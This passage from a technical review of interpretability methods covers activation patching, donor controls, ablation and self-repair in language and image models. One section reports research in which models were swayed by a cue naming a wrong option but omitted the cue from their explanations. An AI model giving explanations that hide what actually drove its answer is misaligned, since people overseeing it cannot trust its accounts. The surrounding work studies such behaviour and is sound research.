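Neither the gate nor the comparison with distractors rules out a default answer. The network described in the first section, which produces Paris whenever something disturbs it, would get a donor-against-distractor score of 0.83 for any disturbance if the donor's answer were Paris.

Models differ in which option they choose by default. In *CARTE* (2026), a multiple-choice test of knowledge about France, several models answered at chance level or had no training as assistants. Without examples in the prompt, Claire-7B mostly chose option D, CroissantLLM Chat chose C, Luciole-1B chose B and the base version of Gemma-4-E2B chose A. Adding examples removed much of this bias in the base models but not in the models at chance level. A patch that damages a model badly enough to make it guess could expose a similar bias.

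A table of outputs for each donor class shows the tendency. In an invented example, the recipient's answer is always Rome, and the researcher patches the same component from Paris donors and Berlin donors.

| Donor's answer | Output Rome | Output Paris | Output Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Berlin | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With Berlin donors, the donor-match rate is 50% and Berlin beats Paris by 40 points. This looks like strong evidence of transfer, but Paris donors also produce Berlin half the time, so the result has nothing to do with the donor's city. The correction compares two figures in the same column:

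gain for Berlin = rate of Berlin with Berlin donors − rate of Berlin with other donors

Here it is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. Quirke's subtraction donor, described in the first section, served the same purpose.

The correction can also uncover a transfer that a habit conceals:

| Donor's answer | Output Rome | Output Paris | Output Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Berlin | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

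Changing the donor from Berlin to Paris raises the rate of Paris answers from 0.05 to 0.30, a gain of 0.25. Berlin's gain is also 0.25, even though its donor-match rate is more than twice as high. A comparison within the Paris-donor row alone would suggest that the patch failed, because the network still gives Berlin more often than Paris.

Statisticians use the same subtraction to evaluate classifiers. *Evaluation Evaluation a Monte Carlo study* (2015) defines informedness as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For patching, these are the rates of an answer with its own donors and with other donors. *Evaluation* (2020) shows how informedness relates to the uncorrected rate, which in the language of patching gives

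donor-match rate = informedness × (1 − share of donors with that answer) + share of all outputs with that answer

In the second table, informedness for Berlin is 0.25, half of the donors have the answer Berlin, and Berlin makes up 0.525 of all outputs. The donor-match rate for Berlin is therefore 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.525 = 0.65. If the component carries no information about the donor's answer, informedness is 0 and the match rate equals the network's overall rate of giving that answer.

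#### Which donors belong in the baseline

The baseline should exclude the donor class under test. Averaging Berlin's rate over both rows of the second table gives 0.525, and subtracting this from 0.65 halves the gain to 0.125. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), which tries to identify donors from patterns of errors, corrected a related mistake. An early version subtracted an average that included the measurement being evaluated, so the study recalculated its results with a baseline from separate data.

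The baseline also should not contain the information that the patch is supposed to carry. A prompt about the Louvre has the same answer, Paris, as the Eiffel Tower prompt, so subtracting its effect would remove a real transfer. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with a correction that divides a model's answers by those it gives without evidence. The correction helped models that preferred certain labels but harmed a model that relied on the options' definitions. Those definitions were still present in the run without evidence, so the correction removed information the model needed.

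Random noise is a poor substitute for other donors because a network's default can depend on what disturbs it. *FG-UAP* (2022) studied the kind of fixed image changes described in the first section. For each change, the most common wrong label was the one the classifier gave to the change when shown it alone. A default measured with noise might therefore differ from the default after patching.

Defaults can depend on the recipient too. *Universal adversarial perturbations* recorded the most common wrong label for each original class of image, and this label differed between groups of classes. If Paris donors went mostly into prompts about Rome and Berlin donors mostly into prompts about Madrid, a difference between the rows of the table could come from the recipients. Patching every recipient with donors of every class avoids this. The researcher can then shuffle the donor labels within each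 recipient many times and check whether the real gain is larger than the gains from shuffled labels.

An average gain over all classes can hide a class that does not transfer. For the same reason, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports the results for each direction of patching separately. In a larger version of the city experiment, a component might transfer Paris and Berlin reliably but have no effect for Madrid, which would be clear only from each city's gain.

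## Choosing donors that isolate what is carried

A patch from the Eiffel Tower prompt that raises the model's score for "Paris" and leaves its score for "Berlin" unchanged has a directional effect, but that effect alone does not identify what the patch carried. The component might hold the landmark, which later layers use to look up the city, or it might hold the answer, "Paris". If the two prompts also differ in wording or format, the component might hold that difference, which could happen to make "Paris" more likely.

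To separate these explanations, researchers repeat the patch with a matched control that differs from the first patch only in the feature the claim is about. If the component carries that feature, the control should not have the same effect.

### Five control donors

Suppose a language model is given the prompt "Which number is smallest: 3, 5 or 8?", and a researcher believes that one attention head carries the operation, meaning whether to pick the smallest or the largest. The obvious donor is a prompt asking for the largest of the same three numbers. The answer to that prompt is 8, and the patched run should also give 8 if the head carries the operation. This donor therefore cannot distinguish the operation from a finished answer, although other donors can.

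| Donor | Donor's own answer | Patched answer if the head carries the operation | Patched answer if it carries the finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 3, 5, 8 (the main donor) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The recipient itself | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Largest of 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| "Pick the lowest: 5, 6, 9" | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Capital of Japan | Tokyo | No particular number | Tokyo |
| Main donor's vector, scrambled | – | No particular number | No particular number |

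Copying the recipient's own activity back into it should leave the output unchanged. If the output changes, the procedure has a fault, such as reading from one token position and writing to another. But this check cannot confirm that the researcher chose the right head, because reading from and writing to the same wrong head also leaves the output unchanged.

A donor with the same answer as the recipient but a different operation tests whether the answer string explains the effect. If the recipient's answer is 3, for example, the donor could be a prompt for the largest of 1, 2 and 3. A head that carries the string "3" would leave the output unchanged, while a head that carries "largest" would change it to 8, the largest number in the recipient's prompt.

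A donor can instead keep the recipient's operation and change the wording, as in "Pick the lowest: 5, 6, 9". Patching a head that carries only the operation should then have no effect. Any change in the output must come from something else in the donor prompt, such as its wording, format, numbers or answer.

An unrelated donor tests whether any foreign activity would have had the same effect. A wrong-attribute donor is a more closely matched control. If the claim is about an object's colour, for example, the control donor changes the object's size instead.

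A researcher can scramble a donor by shuffling the entries of its vector. The shuffled vector has the same length and contains the same numbers, but it no longer has the pattern that later layers could use. This tests whether the size of the disturbance explains the result. However, scrambled vectors are unlike the network's normal activity, so they may disturb the output more or less than a real donor does.

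### Four tests of the same heads

Quirke's experiment on clock times, described in the first section, is part of a larger study of whether heads that matter for an operation also carry it. The study covers Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, three open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It uses 25 prompts for each of five kinds of question (arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times), and includes factual questions for comparison. Quirke ran four tests and called them an evidence ladder.

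Quirke first tested for necessity by zeroing each head. A head's score was the fall in the correct answer's log-probability on one kind of question, minus the largest fall on any other kind. The five highest-scoring heads formed a set for each model and kind of question. In 13 of the 18 combinations, the set was cleanly selective for its own kind. In two more, zeroing the set also hurt performance on other kinds, and in the remaining three the set failed the test.

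The next test measured whether a simple classifier could read information about the task from the heads' activity (decodability). The classifier identified the kind of question with 76% to 93% accuracy. This is weak evidence about these particular heads, because randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the kinds of question at least as well.

In the repair test, Quirke zeroed the heads and then restored their original activity at either the prompt tokens or the answer tokens. For the leading clock-time head in Qwen, restoring activity at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer tokens repaired only 6%. The head therefore contributes while the model processes the prompt. But a head that produced the same vector on every prompt would also pass this test, because restoring that vector would undo the damage from zeroing it. Yavuz's nearly constant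 neurons would probably pass for the same reason.

Only the fourth test, transfer, moves activity from one prompt to another. The donor and recipient prompts shared a template, a set of candidate answers and an answer format, but asked for opposite operations. A patch counted as a transfer only if it changed which answer ranked first and outperformed the matched controls. Quirke ran the full test in about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of question.

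#### The clock-time head

In the first section's example, the addition donor raised the log-probability of its own answer by 1.209, but a control donor that used subtraction, as the recipient did, raised the log-probability of that same answer by 1.338. Without the control, the addition patch would have looked like a transfer. It raised the donor's answer by 1.489 relative to the correct answer, so the correct answer's log-probability must have fallen by about 0.28. On Yavuz's plot of the two answers, this patch would appear above and to the left of the origin, where a transfer is expected to appear.

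The control also reduced how often the correct answer ranked first, from 62.5% of prompts to 50%. If the head carried just the operation, a donor that differed only in the surface form of the question should not have had this effect.

Patching all five selected heads had a similar result, with a rise of 1.328 from the addition donor and 1.600 from the control. Even impossible answers and answers in the wrong format became more likely, which a comparison with distractors would also have shown. Quirke does not give full confidence intervals for these patches, so the control's effect may not be larger. But there is no sign that the addition donor had the larger effect it should have if the patch transferred the operation.

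#### Heads that transfer nothing

In most of the other cases, the patch had almost no effect on the donor's answer.

| Model, question and head | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change in donor answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits, third-ranked head | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison, second-ranked head | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison, third-ranked head | 104% | −0.015 |
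| Mistral, dates, top-ranked head | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison, top-ranked head | 95% | +0.126 |

Every head in the table passed the first three tests. In Llama's comparison questions, copying in the recipient's own activity had an effect close to zero, so an unstable procedure does not explain the failures there.

Mistral's comparison heads resembled the clock-time head. The donor's answer gained 0.236 on the correct answer, but it gained 0.279 when the donor used the same comparison as the recipient. Patching all five heads lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 64.5%, and patching from donors with the same answer as the recipient lowered it from 72.5% to 60.0%. The patches disturbed the model's answers whether or not the donor's answer differed from the recipient's.

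Restoring the activity of one Qwen arithmetic head at the answer positions repaired all the damage from zeroing it, but restoring it at the prompt positions repaired only 2%. Patching five heads at the last four tokens raised the donor's answer by 0.460, and nearly all of the effect disappeared when Quirke left that head out. The head seems to support a particular answer late in the computation, so patching it can favour the donor's answer without transferring an operation.

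The result closest to a transfer came from a different Qwen head, where a few directions carried information about the order of numbers, letters and dates. Adding this information at a later layer raised the score of the donor's answer by 0.222, and the effect grew steadily with the strength of the addition. But on ten prompts where the competing answers already had similar scores, the addition changed no answers, and same-answer controls could move the score by a similar amount.

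### What a failed transfer leaves open

A failed transfer might mean the head does not carry the operation, or that the test cannot detect it. To find out which, Quirke looked for positive controls, cases where a transferable state was known to exist.

One positive control used a function vector, an average of activity over prompts that demonstrate a task through examples. Adding such a vector to a prompt can make a model perform the task. In Qwen, adding one to prompts that did not specify the task raised the success rate on comparisons from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, adding the same vector left the success rate at zero. The attention-head tests all had to overcome an explicit instruction, so this control does not show that they could have worked.

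For the other positive control, Quirke trained three copies of a tiny transformer to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. All three learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the operation compactly in the activity at the instruction's position. In that copy, swapping this activity between prompts transferred the operation 97% of the time. Adding the average difference in this activity between addition and subtraction prompts raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, while the most effective random vector of the same length reached 33%.

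This shows that a patch can override an instruction when one vector holds the operation. It does not test attention heads in a large model, where an operation might be spread across many heads or reach the answer through the MLPs. The other two copies solved the task without a compact carrier, so this test can find nothing even when a network performs the operation perfectly. Quirke therefore concludes that the study did not establish a portable operation in any head, but does not claim that none exists.

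Quirke also tested problems with two operations, such as (*a* ± *b*) × *c*. The choice between addition and subtraction was easy to read from Qwen's activity, but adding the corresponding direction produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 attempts each way. The true rate could still be as high as 10.9%. One of the two directions barely changed the output, so its failure is less informative. The result was also 0 of 32 on (*a* ± *b*) + *c*.

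### Donors that differ in one variable

*Represented Is Not Computed* reports a transfer that passes its donor controls. The researchers trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in a given base. The input contains a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, counted from 0 at the right, and the answer is

⌊*N* / *B*^*D*⌋ mod *B*

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For *N* = 123, *B* = 10 and *D* = 1, the division gives 12.3, rounding down gives 12, and the remainder after dividing by 10 is 2. Three separately trained copies answered 99.83% of new problems correctly on average.

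The formula suggests that the network might calculate *N*/*B*^*D* first and then pass the result on. Linear probes (simple formulas fitted to the network's activations) supported this idea. At the token for *D*, they accounted for 96% of the variation in the quotient. But probes also recovered much of this information from untrained networks, so their success did not show that the trained network used it.

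The patch replaced the information that the answer positions received through attention from the token for *D* and left everything else at that token unchanged. Each recipient had three donors, one with a different *N*, one with a different *B* and one with a different *D*. Every donor's answer differed from the recipient's.

In the example, a donor with *N* = 456 has a quotient of 45.6. If the route carried the quotient, the patched answer should change from 2 to 5. If it carried only the digit position, the answer should stay at 2. A donor with *D* = 0 should change the answer to 3 in either case.

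| What differs in the donor | Runs that give the recipient's answer | Runs that give the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 100% | 0% |
| *B* | 100% | 0% |
| *D* | 0% | 99.84% |

Replacements from donors with a different *N* or *B* left every answer correct, so the route carries neither the quotient nor the finished answer. If it had carried the donor's answer, all three donors should have changed the output. The correct answers also rule out general damage, since the same replacement was made at the same place for every donor.

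These figures come from patching the route at every layer. When the researchers patched only layer 1, donors with a different *D* produced the donor's answer in 67.6% of cases, as described in the first section, so the other layers on the route also carry some of the information about *D*.

A separate experiment supports the same account. The researchers blocked all but about 20% of the attention connections in each network, which preserved 93.4% accuracy. *N*, *B* and *D* travelled to the answer positions mostly by separate routes through the remaining connections. How the answer positions combine the three is still unknown, so they might compute something like the formula.

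This experiment had much easier conditions than Quirke's study. The input is three numbers in a fixed notation, so changing one number changes nothing else, whereas natural-language questions about addition and subtraction also differ in wording. The networks were almost always right before the patch, while Qwen ranked the right answer first on only 62.5% of the clock-time prompts. The patch also covered a whole route rather than a single head.

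### The same rule in different words

In the controls so far, researchers remove the feature under test and check that the effect disappears. They can also keep the feature and change everything else, and the effect should then remain.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used both approaches. The task was to complete three-word patterns of arbitrary words. The third word repeats the first under the ABA rule and the second under the ABB rule. Given only two words and no examples, Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule 1% of the time and the ABB rule 8% of the time. The donors contained ten examples of one rule and ended with the recipient's two words.

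Wessel patched 16 of the model's 208 attention heads. ABA donors raised the rate of ABA answers to 56%, and ABB donors raised the rate of ABB answers to 73%. The recipient prompt was the same in both cases, so the donor's rule must have determined which answer became more common. Patching random heads had almost no effect.

But these donors shared the recipient's words, so the patch might have carried the finished answer. Patching only the heads that retrieve the final word gave 18% ABA answers, which suggests that copying the answer accounts for only part of the effect. Wessel then used donors that followed the same rule but shared no words with the recipient, and patched a group of heads thought to carry the rule. Copying a donor's finished answer would not help here, because the recipient does not contain that word.

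In Llama 3.1-8B, using donors with different words made little difference. On prompts with no examples, the model gave ABA answers 39% of the time with shared-word donors and 36% with different-word donors. On prompts with one example, it gave them 83% of the time with either kind of donor, up from about 60% without a patch.

The other models depended more on the words. With one example in the prompt, donors with different words kept about 69% of the effect in Gemma and 52% in Qwen 3-4B. In those models, a researcher who used only donors with shared words would have attributed too much of the effect to the rule.

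### Two cues with the same effect

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used donor controls to study how models explain their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a cue, a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, the cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models then had to explain their choices, two of the three mentioned the cue in fewer than 2% of explanations.

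A model might still use the cue internally while it writes the explanation. To test this, Eftekharizadeh copied activity from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, and measured the change in the next word's probabilities. The patch had a clear effect of 0.194, but a patch from a donor whose cue named a different wrong option had nearly the same effect, 0.189. If the patches had carried the cue's content, they should have pushed the output in different directions.

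An earlier version of the experiment compared prompts with and without the cue. Removing the cue shortened the prompt, so the activity was copied to the wrong positions and produced an effect of the expected size by accident. Eftekharizadeh replaced the missing cue with a neutral sentence of the same length. The difference between the two cues was then −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022, so a small real effect is still possible. A donor whose cue named a nonexistent option had an effect about ten times that of the real donor.

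Even a difference between the two cues would have been hard to interpret. The answer being explained always matched the first cue and contradicted the second, so the donors differed both in which option they named and in whether the expert agreed with the model. Separating these two factors would require another donor.

#### Scrambling the labels

Eftekharizadeh also tried a narrower intervention, using examples to find the directions in the model's activity that distinguish one cued option from another. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions accounted for about 95% of the difference between cues. Erasing the relevant direction moved the output by 0.28% of the shift that changing the cue produces. The effect was small but reliably larger than the effect of a random direction that matched the typical variation of the model's activity.

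As a stricter control, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels that recorded which option each cue had named, then repeated the whole fitting procedure. The resulting direction contained no systematic information about the cue, yet it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance to count a result as specific only if a control reproduced less than half of the effect, so this result did not qualify, although it would have if the random direction had been the only control.

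A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did meet the standard on one test, which set the component along the cue direction to the value it would have had with the other cue. But the edit along the cue direction was nearly three times as large as the one along the scrambled-label direction and about twelve times as large as the one along the random direction. Although all the directions had the same length, the edits differed in size because the model's activity varied more along some directions than others. The larger edit could explain the larger effect.

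### Wrong attributes and irrelevant changes

Donor controls work the same way when the output is a picture. In *LOCUS*, Zijun Huang (2026) studied Janus-Pro-7B, a model that draws an image as a sequence of 576 tokens, starting at the top. The recipient prompt might ask for a blue car and the donor prompt for a red one. The patch copies the donor's activity into the recipient's run at some or all image tokens, and an automatic classifier checks whether the car has turned red.

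In a first test on six pairs, a donor that differed in colour changed the colour in every pair when the patch covered the whole sequence. The colour did not change in any pair when the patch covered only the first 11 tokens, or when the donor differed in size. A larger test with 22 to 24 pairs per attribute gave less clear results.

| Attribute | Matching donor, whole sequence | Wrong-attribute donor, whole sequence | Matching donor, start of sequence only |
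|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96% | 21% | 8% |
| Size | 77% | 45% | 14% |
| Material | 91% | 17% | 0% |

Subtracting the wrong-attribute rate leaves 75 points for colour and 74 for material, but only 32 for size. Zijun Huang attributes the high control rate for size to the classifier, whose "small" and "large" labels are affected by other changes in appearance. The control therefore also measured how often the scoring method falsely detects a change.

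Patching the whole sequence replaces a great deal of activity, and in a second image generator, LlamaGen-XL, it reproduced the donor's picture exactly. The control shows that the donor has to differ in the right attribute, but not that the patched activity carries colour separately from the rest of the image. Narrower patches locate the colour better. When Zijun Huang applied a 96-token patch to new objects and colours, patching at the position predicted from earlier tests changed the colour in 34% of 38 cases, while patching near the end of the sequence never changed it.

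In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count the objects of a given colour in one quarter of a picture, where the correct answer was 0, 1 or 2. While the model was writing out its reasoning, they replaced its stored activity for the image with activity from a donor picture, in which they had recoloured objects so that the correct count was one of the other two numbers.

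Both kinds of donor made their own count more common when the swap came before the model had written the colours it needed. Later swaps produced no observed increase. By then the model could take the colours from its own text, although its answer might also have already been fixed.

Osaka and colleagues measured the increase against runs without a swap. As the previous section explained, that comparison can make damage alone look directional, especially with only three possible answers. Their control donors reduce this concern. Swapping in the recipient's own image activity reproduced the original text token for token in every case they checked, and recolouring an object outside the relevant quarter caused no clear loss of accuracy. The swap therefore does not seem to damage the count unless the donor picture changes the objects to be counted.

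Using donors with two different counts also guards against mistaking a default answer for the donor's effect. In a related experiment, Osaka and colleagues blocked the model's access to the image both while it processed the question and while it generated the answer, and it often output "0". Such a default could raise the rate for one of the two donor counts but not both.

### Real survey answers and a scrambled donor

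A donor's answer need not come from the network at all. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, asked Mistral-7B to predict how members of a demographic group would answer questions from real opinion surveys. Each group combined two attributes, such as race and religion or age and political party. The patch copied activity from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another, and Robbani compared the result with the answers that people in the donor group had actually given:

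shift = *W*(recipient's prediction, donor group's real answers) − *W*(patched prediction, donor group's real answers)

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one set of answers into another. A positive shift means the patch brought the prediction closer to the donor group's real opinions.

This score can separate useful movement from a mere change in the output, but it also depends on how accurately the model represents the groups. If the model represents the donor group inaccurately, a perfect transfer of that representation could produce a negative shift. Identity also had very little effect on the model's output. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt produced an average shift of about 0.004, while the model's average error was about 0.37, so even a complete transfer would usually have been difficult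 to detect.

Patching all 32 heads in layer 11 had a clear effect for only one of the six kinds of group, those defined by race and political ideology. For these groups, the patch produced 42% of the shift that came from replacing the whole identity, and the result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. For groups defined by age and party, the figure was 41%, but it was not significant after the correction.

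The scrambled donor helped explain why patching a single head moved predictions away from the donor group's real answers for groups defined by race and religion. Patching this head gave worse results than patching a random head in all 12 pairs of groups. To test whether replacing part of the model's activity had simply damaged its predictions, Robbani shuffled the 128 numbers in the donor's vector and repeated the patch.

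The scrambled vector changed the output about twice as much as the real one but did not consistently move it towards or away from the donor group's answers. If the size of the disturbance had caused the harm, the scrambled vector should have caused more. The real vector's consistent effect therefore depended on the structure of the donor's activity, even though it was in the wrong direction.

It is less certain whether the effect depended on the particular group. Robbani also patched in activity from other groups defined by race and religion, which had weak effects in the same direction. The paired donor's effect was larger than their average, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.073). The scrambled donor rules out the size of the disturbance as an explanation, but only the donors from other groups could show that the head carries a specific identity, and that comparison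 is inconclusive with 12 pairs.

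## When damage and transfer disagree

Damage and transfer measure different things, so they can disagree without contradiction. Patching a component can ruin the recipient's answer without producing the donor's. A patch can also produce the donor's answer even though the network performs well without the component.

### Damage without transfer

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) reports a clear case of damage alone. Bektursun took six middle layers of Gemma 4 31B, an open language model trained on text, froze their weights, and trained a small input layer and output layer around them to solve problems about strings of bits. One task was associative recall, in which the network must return the item from a list that goes with a given cue. Of the 192 attention heads in those layers, Bektursun singled out four that attend to matching words in English sentences and also matter for the bit tasks.

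Head 2 in layer 27 was the most important of the four on the recall task. Bektursun patched in its activity from a donor with a different answer, and did the same with head 5 in that layer for comparison.

| Patched head | Output bits that match the recipient's answer | Output bits that match the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | – |
| Head 2 | 56% | 52% |
| Head 5 (comparison) | 94% | 52% |

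Guessing would get 50% of the bits right, since each bit is 0 or 1. Any two answers agree on about half of their bits, so the output matches 52% of the donor's bits even after the harmless patch of head 5. A complete transfer would raise the match with the donor to about 94% and lower the match with the recipient to about 52%. The fall in the recipient match to 56% is therefore, on its own, almost as consistent with a complete transfer as with damage.

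The two match rates also suggest that the patch broke the retrieval rather than mixing the two answers. If the patch had left the network evenly split between the answers, the bits on which they agree would have stayed correct, and both match rates would have been about 73%. The actual rates imply that even those shared bits were right only about 58% of the time.

One possible reason is that head 2 supports the retrieval without holding the item or the cue, much as Quirke's heads support arithmetic without carrying the operation. Another is that it holds only part of the cue. Patching it would then create a cue that is part donor's and part recipient's and matches nothing on the list, whereas patching all the heads that hold the cue at once should produce the donor's answer. Bektursun patched only one head at a time, so the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

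Other components carrying the same information might also override a patched head, but that should normally leave the recipient's answer intact. This explanation fits Bektursun's other tasks better. Patching the named heads on copying, addition and a cellular automaton changed accuracy by at most one percentage point and left the match with the donor at 50% or 51%.

On the recall task, zeroing all four named heads raised the error only from 5% to 7%, which suggests that other heads can do the retrieval. Keeping those four and zeroing the other 188 raised the error to 48%, close to chance. Patching head 2 did far more harm than zeroing it along with the other three named heads, perhaps because a wrong value causes more errors in later layers than a missing one. However, Bektursun notes that retrained copies of the system rely on different heads, so the patching and zeroing results may come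 from different copies. In an earlier test, zeroing head 2 alone had raised the error by 9.7 points.

### Transfer without damage

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation depend on different quantities. The proof assumes that several components, called carriers, each add a contribution to a single score, and that the sign of the score decides between two answers. If *c*(*x*) is one carrier's contribution on input *x*, then

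- patching the carrier changes the recipient's score by *c*(donor) − *c*(recipient)
- zeroing the carrier changes the recipient's score by −*c*(recipient)

The effect of patching a component depends on how much its contribution differs between the two inputs, while the effect of zeroing it depends only on the size of its contribution in the recipient run. Either effect can be large when the other is small. For example, Yavuz's nearly constant neurons contribute a lot on every input, so zeroing them has a large effect even though patching them has little.

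Khemais constructs an example of the opposite case with three carriers. Each carrier contributes −0.5 on the recipient and +1 on the donor, and the rest of the network adds 0.5 on both. A negative score gives the recipient's answer and a positive score gives the donor's.

| Run | Calculation | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | −0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 | −1.0 | Recipient's |
| Donor | 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 | 3.5 | Donor's |
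| One carrier patched | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.5 | Donor's |
| One carrier zeroed | 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 | −0.5 | Recipient's |
| All three zeroed | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.5 | 0.5 | Donor's |

Patching any one carrier changes the answer, but zeroing any one does not. A researcher who only patched would conclude that each carrier decides the answer, and one who only zeroed single carriers would conclude that none matters.

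The example works in only one direction, like Huang and Liu's patches between 15 and 17. Copying a carrier's value from the recipient run into the donor run lowers the score from 3.5 to 2, so the model still gives the donor's answer.

Even when there is only one carrier, patching can flip an answer that ablation does not change. Ablating the carrier by replacing its value with the average over the two inputs moves the score half as far as patching does. If the recipient's score is −1 and patching adds 1.5, the score rises to 0.5 and the answer flips. Ablation adds only 0.75, which leaves the score at −0.25 and the answer unchanged.

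Khemais found a milder version of this disagreement in a small trained transformer. Its input was a list of keys and values, followed by a marker and a symbol. The marker indicated whether the symbol was the key to look up or a code that the network first had to translate into the key. Patching the first layer's MLP between the two input formats gave a median recovered fraction of 1.043 and changed the top answer in 85% of cases.

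Khemais then edited the weights to remove the directions in which the MLP's activity differed between formats. The network still answered 57% of the coded questions correctly, so the MLP was not strictly necessary, but the damage was considerable. Nearly all the errors came from looking up the coded symbol as if it were the key. The ablation also pushed the answers in a predictable direction, because without the translation step the network took the symbol literally.

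Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy, as in the constructed example. But the search for carriers found only this one site where a patch was enough to change the answer, so the evidence for redundancy is indirect. The difference between the two formulas could explain the disagreement by itself.

The theorem also assumes that removing one carrier leaves the others' contributions unchanged. In real networks, later components often respond to the removal. Across 39 ablations in five trained networks, Khemais found that the larger this response was, the less accurately the theory predicted the answers (a rank correlation of −0.83).

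### Self-repair

Later components sometimes undo part of the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much every other layer contributed directly to the logit of the original answer.

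After an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, caused this compensation, but this model was trained without it.

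#### Finding the backups

Self-repair can make essential components look dispensable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using the smallest GPT-2 and the sentences about Mary and John. Three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. The logit difference between the names is originally 2.57, and zeroing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight known backup heads compensate. Zeroing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

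Backup heads are hard to find by testing one head at a time. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every such test on the intact network. Their method therefore zeroes each head twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the three main heads, and ranks heads by how much the effect of zeroing them grows. A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

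The researchers also removed the main heads while holding the top-ranked backups at their original outputs. The logit difference then fell sharply, so the change in the backups' activity had been compensating for the loss of the main heads. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant unless the researcher has also removed its likely backups.

#### Backups or counterweights?

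In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that components switch on after an ablation. They argue that many components oppose a signal all the time, and that weakening the signal weakens this opposition.

The experiments used four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a range of values, which they call doses. A dose of +1 is the neuron's own value in the recipient run, −1 is its value in the donor run, and 0 is halfway between them. Zeroing a neuron or setting it to its mean also corresponds to some dose, but that dose varies by prompt and the researcher doesn't control it.

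At each dose, they measured how strongly later components supported the correct verdict. Between −1 and +1, the results closely followed a straight line:

support = baseline + *γ* × dose

A counterweight has a negative *γ*, so its support for the verdict grows as the dose falls. Of 81 later components, 68 had a *γ* reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two other doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range, whereas a backup that switched on at a threshold would show no response at first and then a rise. In GPT-2, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test on the Mary and John sentences followed the same straight-line pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

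This is good evidence that counterweights exist, but it doesn't show that they explain all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, and studied mainly one task. Both accounts may be partly right. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing ten retrieval heads one after another from the language model Pythia-410M increased the contribution of backup heads. It also gradually weakened other heads' normal suppression of copied words until almost none was left.

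The two mechanisms should affect patching differently. A backup that responds only to a missing signal would stay inactive during a patch, because the donor's signal is present. It would therefore hide the damage caused by ablation but leave the transfer intact. A counterweight would also oppose the donor's signal. By the formula above, its support changes twice as much when the dose goes from +1 to −1 as when it goes from +1 to 0, so it should reduce both the transfer and the damage.

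### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some components affect how confident the network is without favouring any particular answer. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied one such group, entropy neurons, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads probability over its possible answers. They found these neurons in the last layer of models from several families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

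An entropy neuron affects the logits indirectly. In the smallest GPT-2, the final vector has 768 dimensions, but about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions, which makes the vector longer without changing the part that determines the answer. As with massive activations, the rescaling step (here called LayerNorm) then shrinks everything else in the vector, which brings the logits closer together.

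In the Colosseum example, halving the logits of 2.08, 0 and 0 changes the probabilities as follows:

| | Rome | Paris | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Logits halved | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

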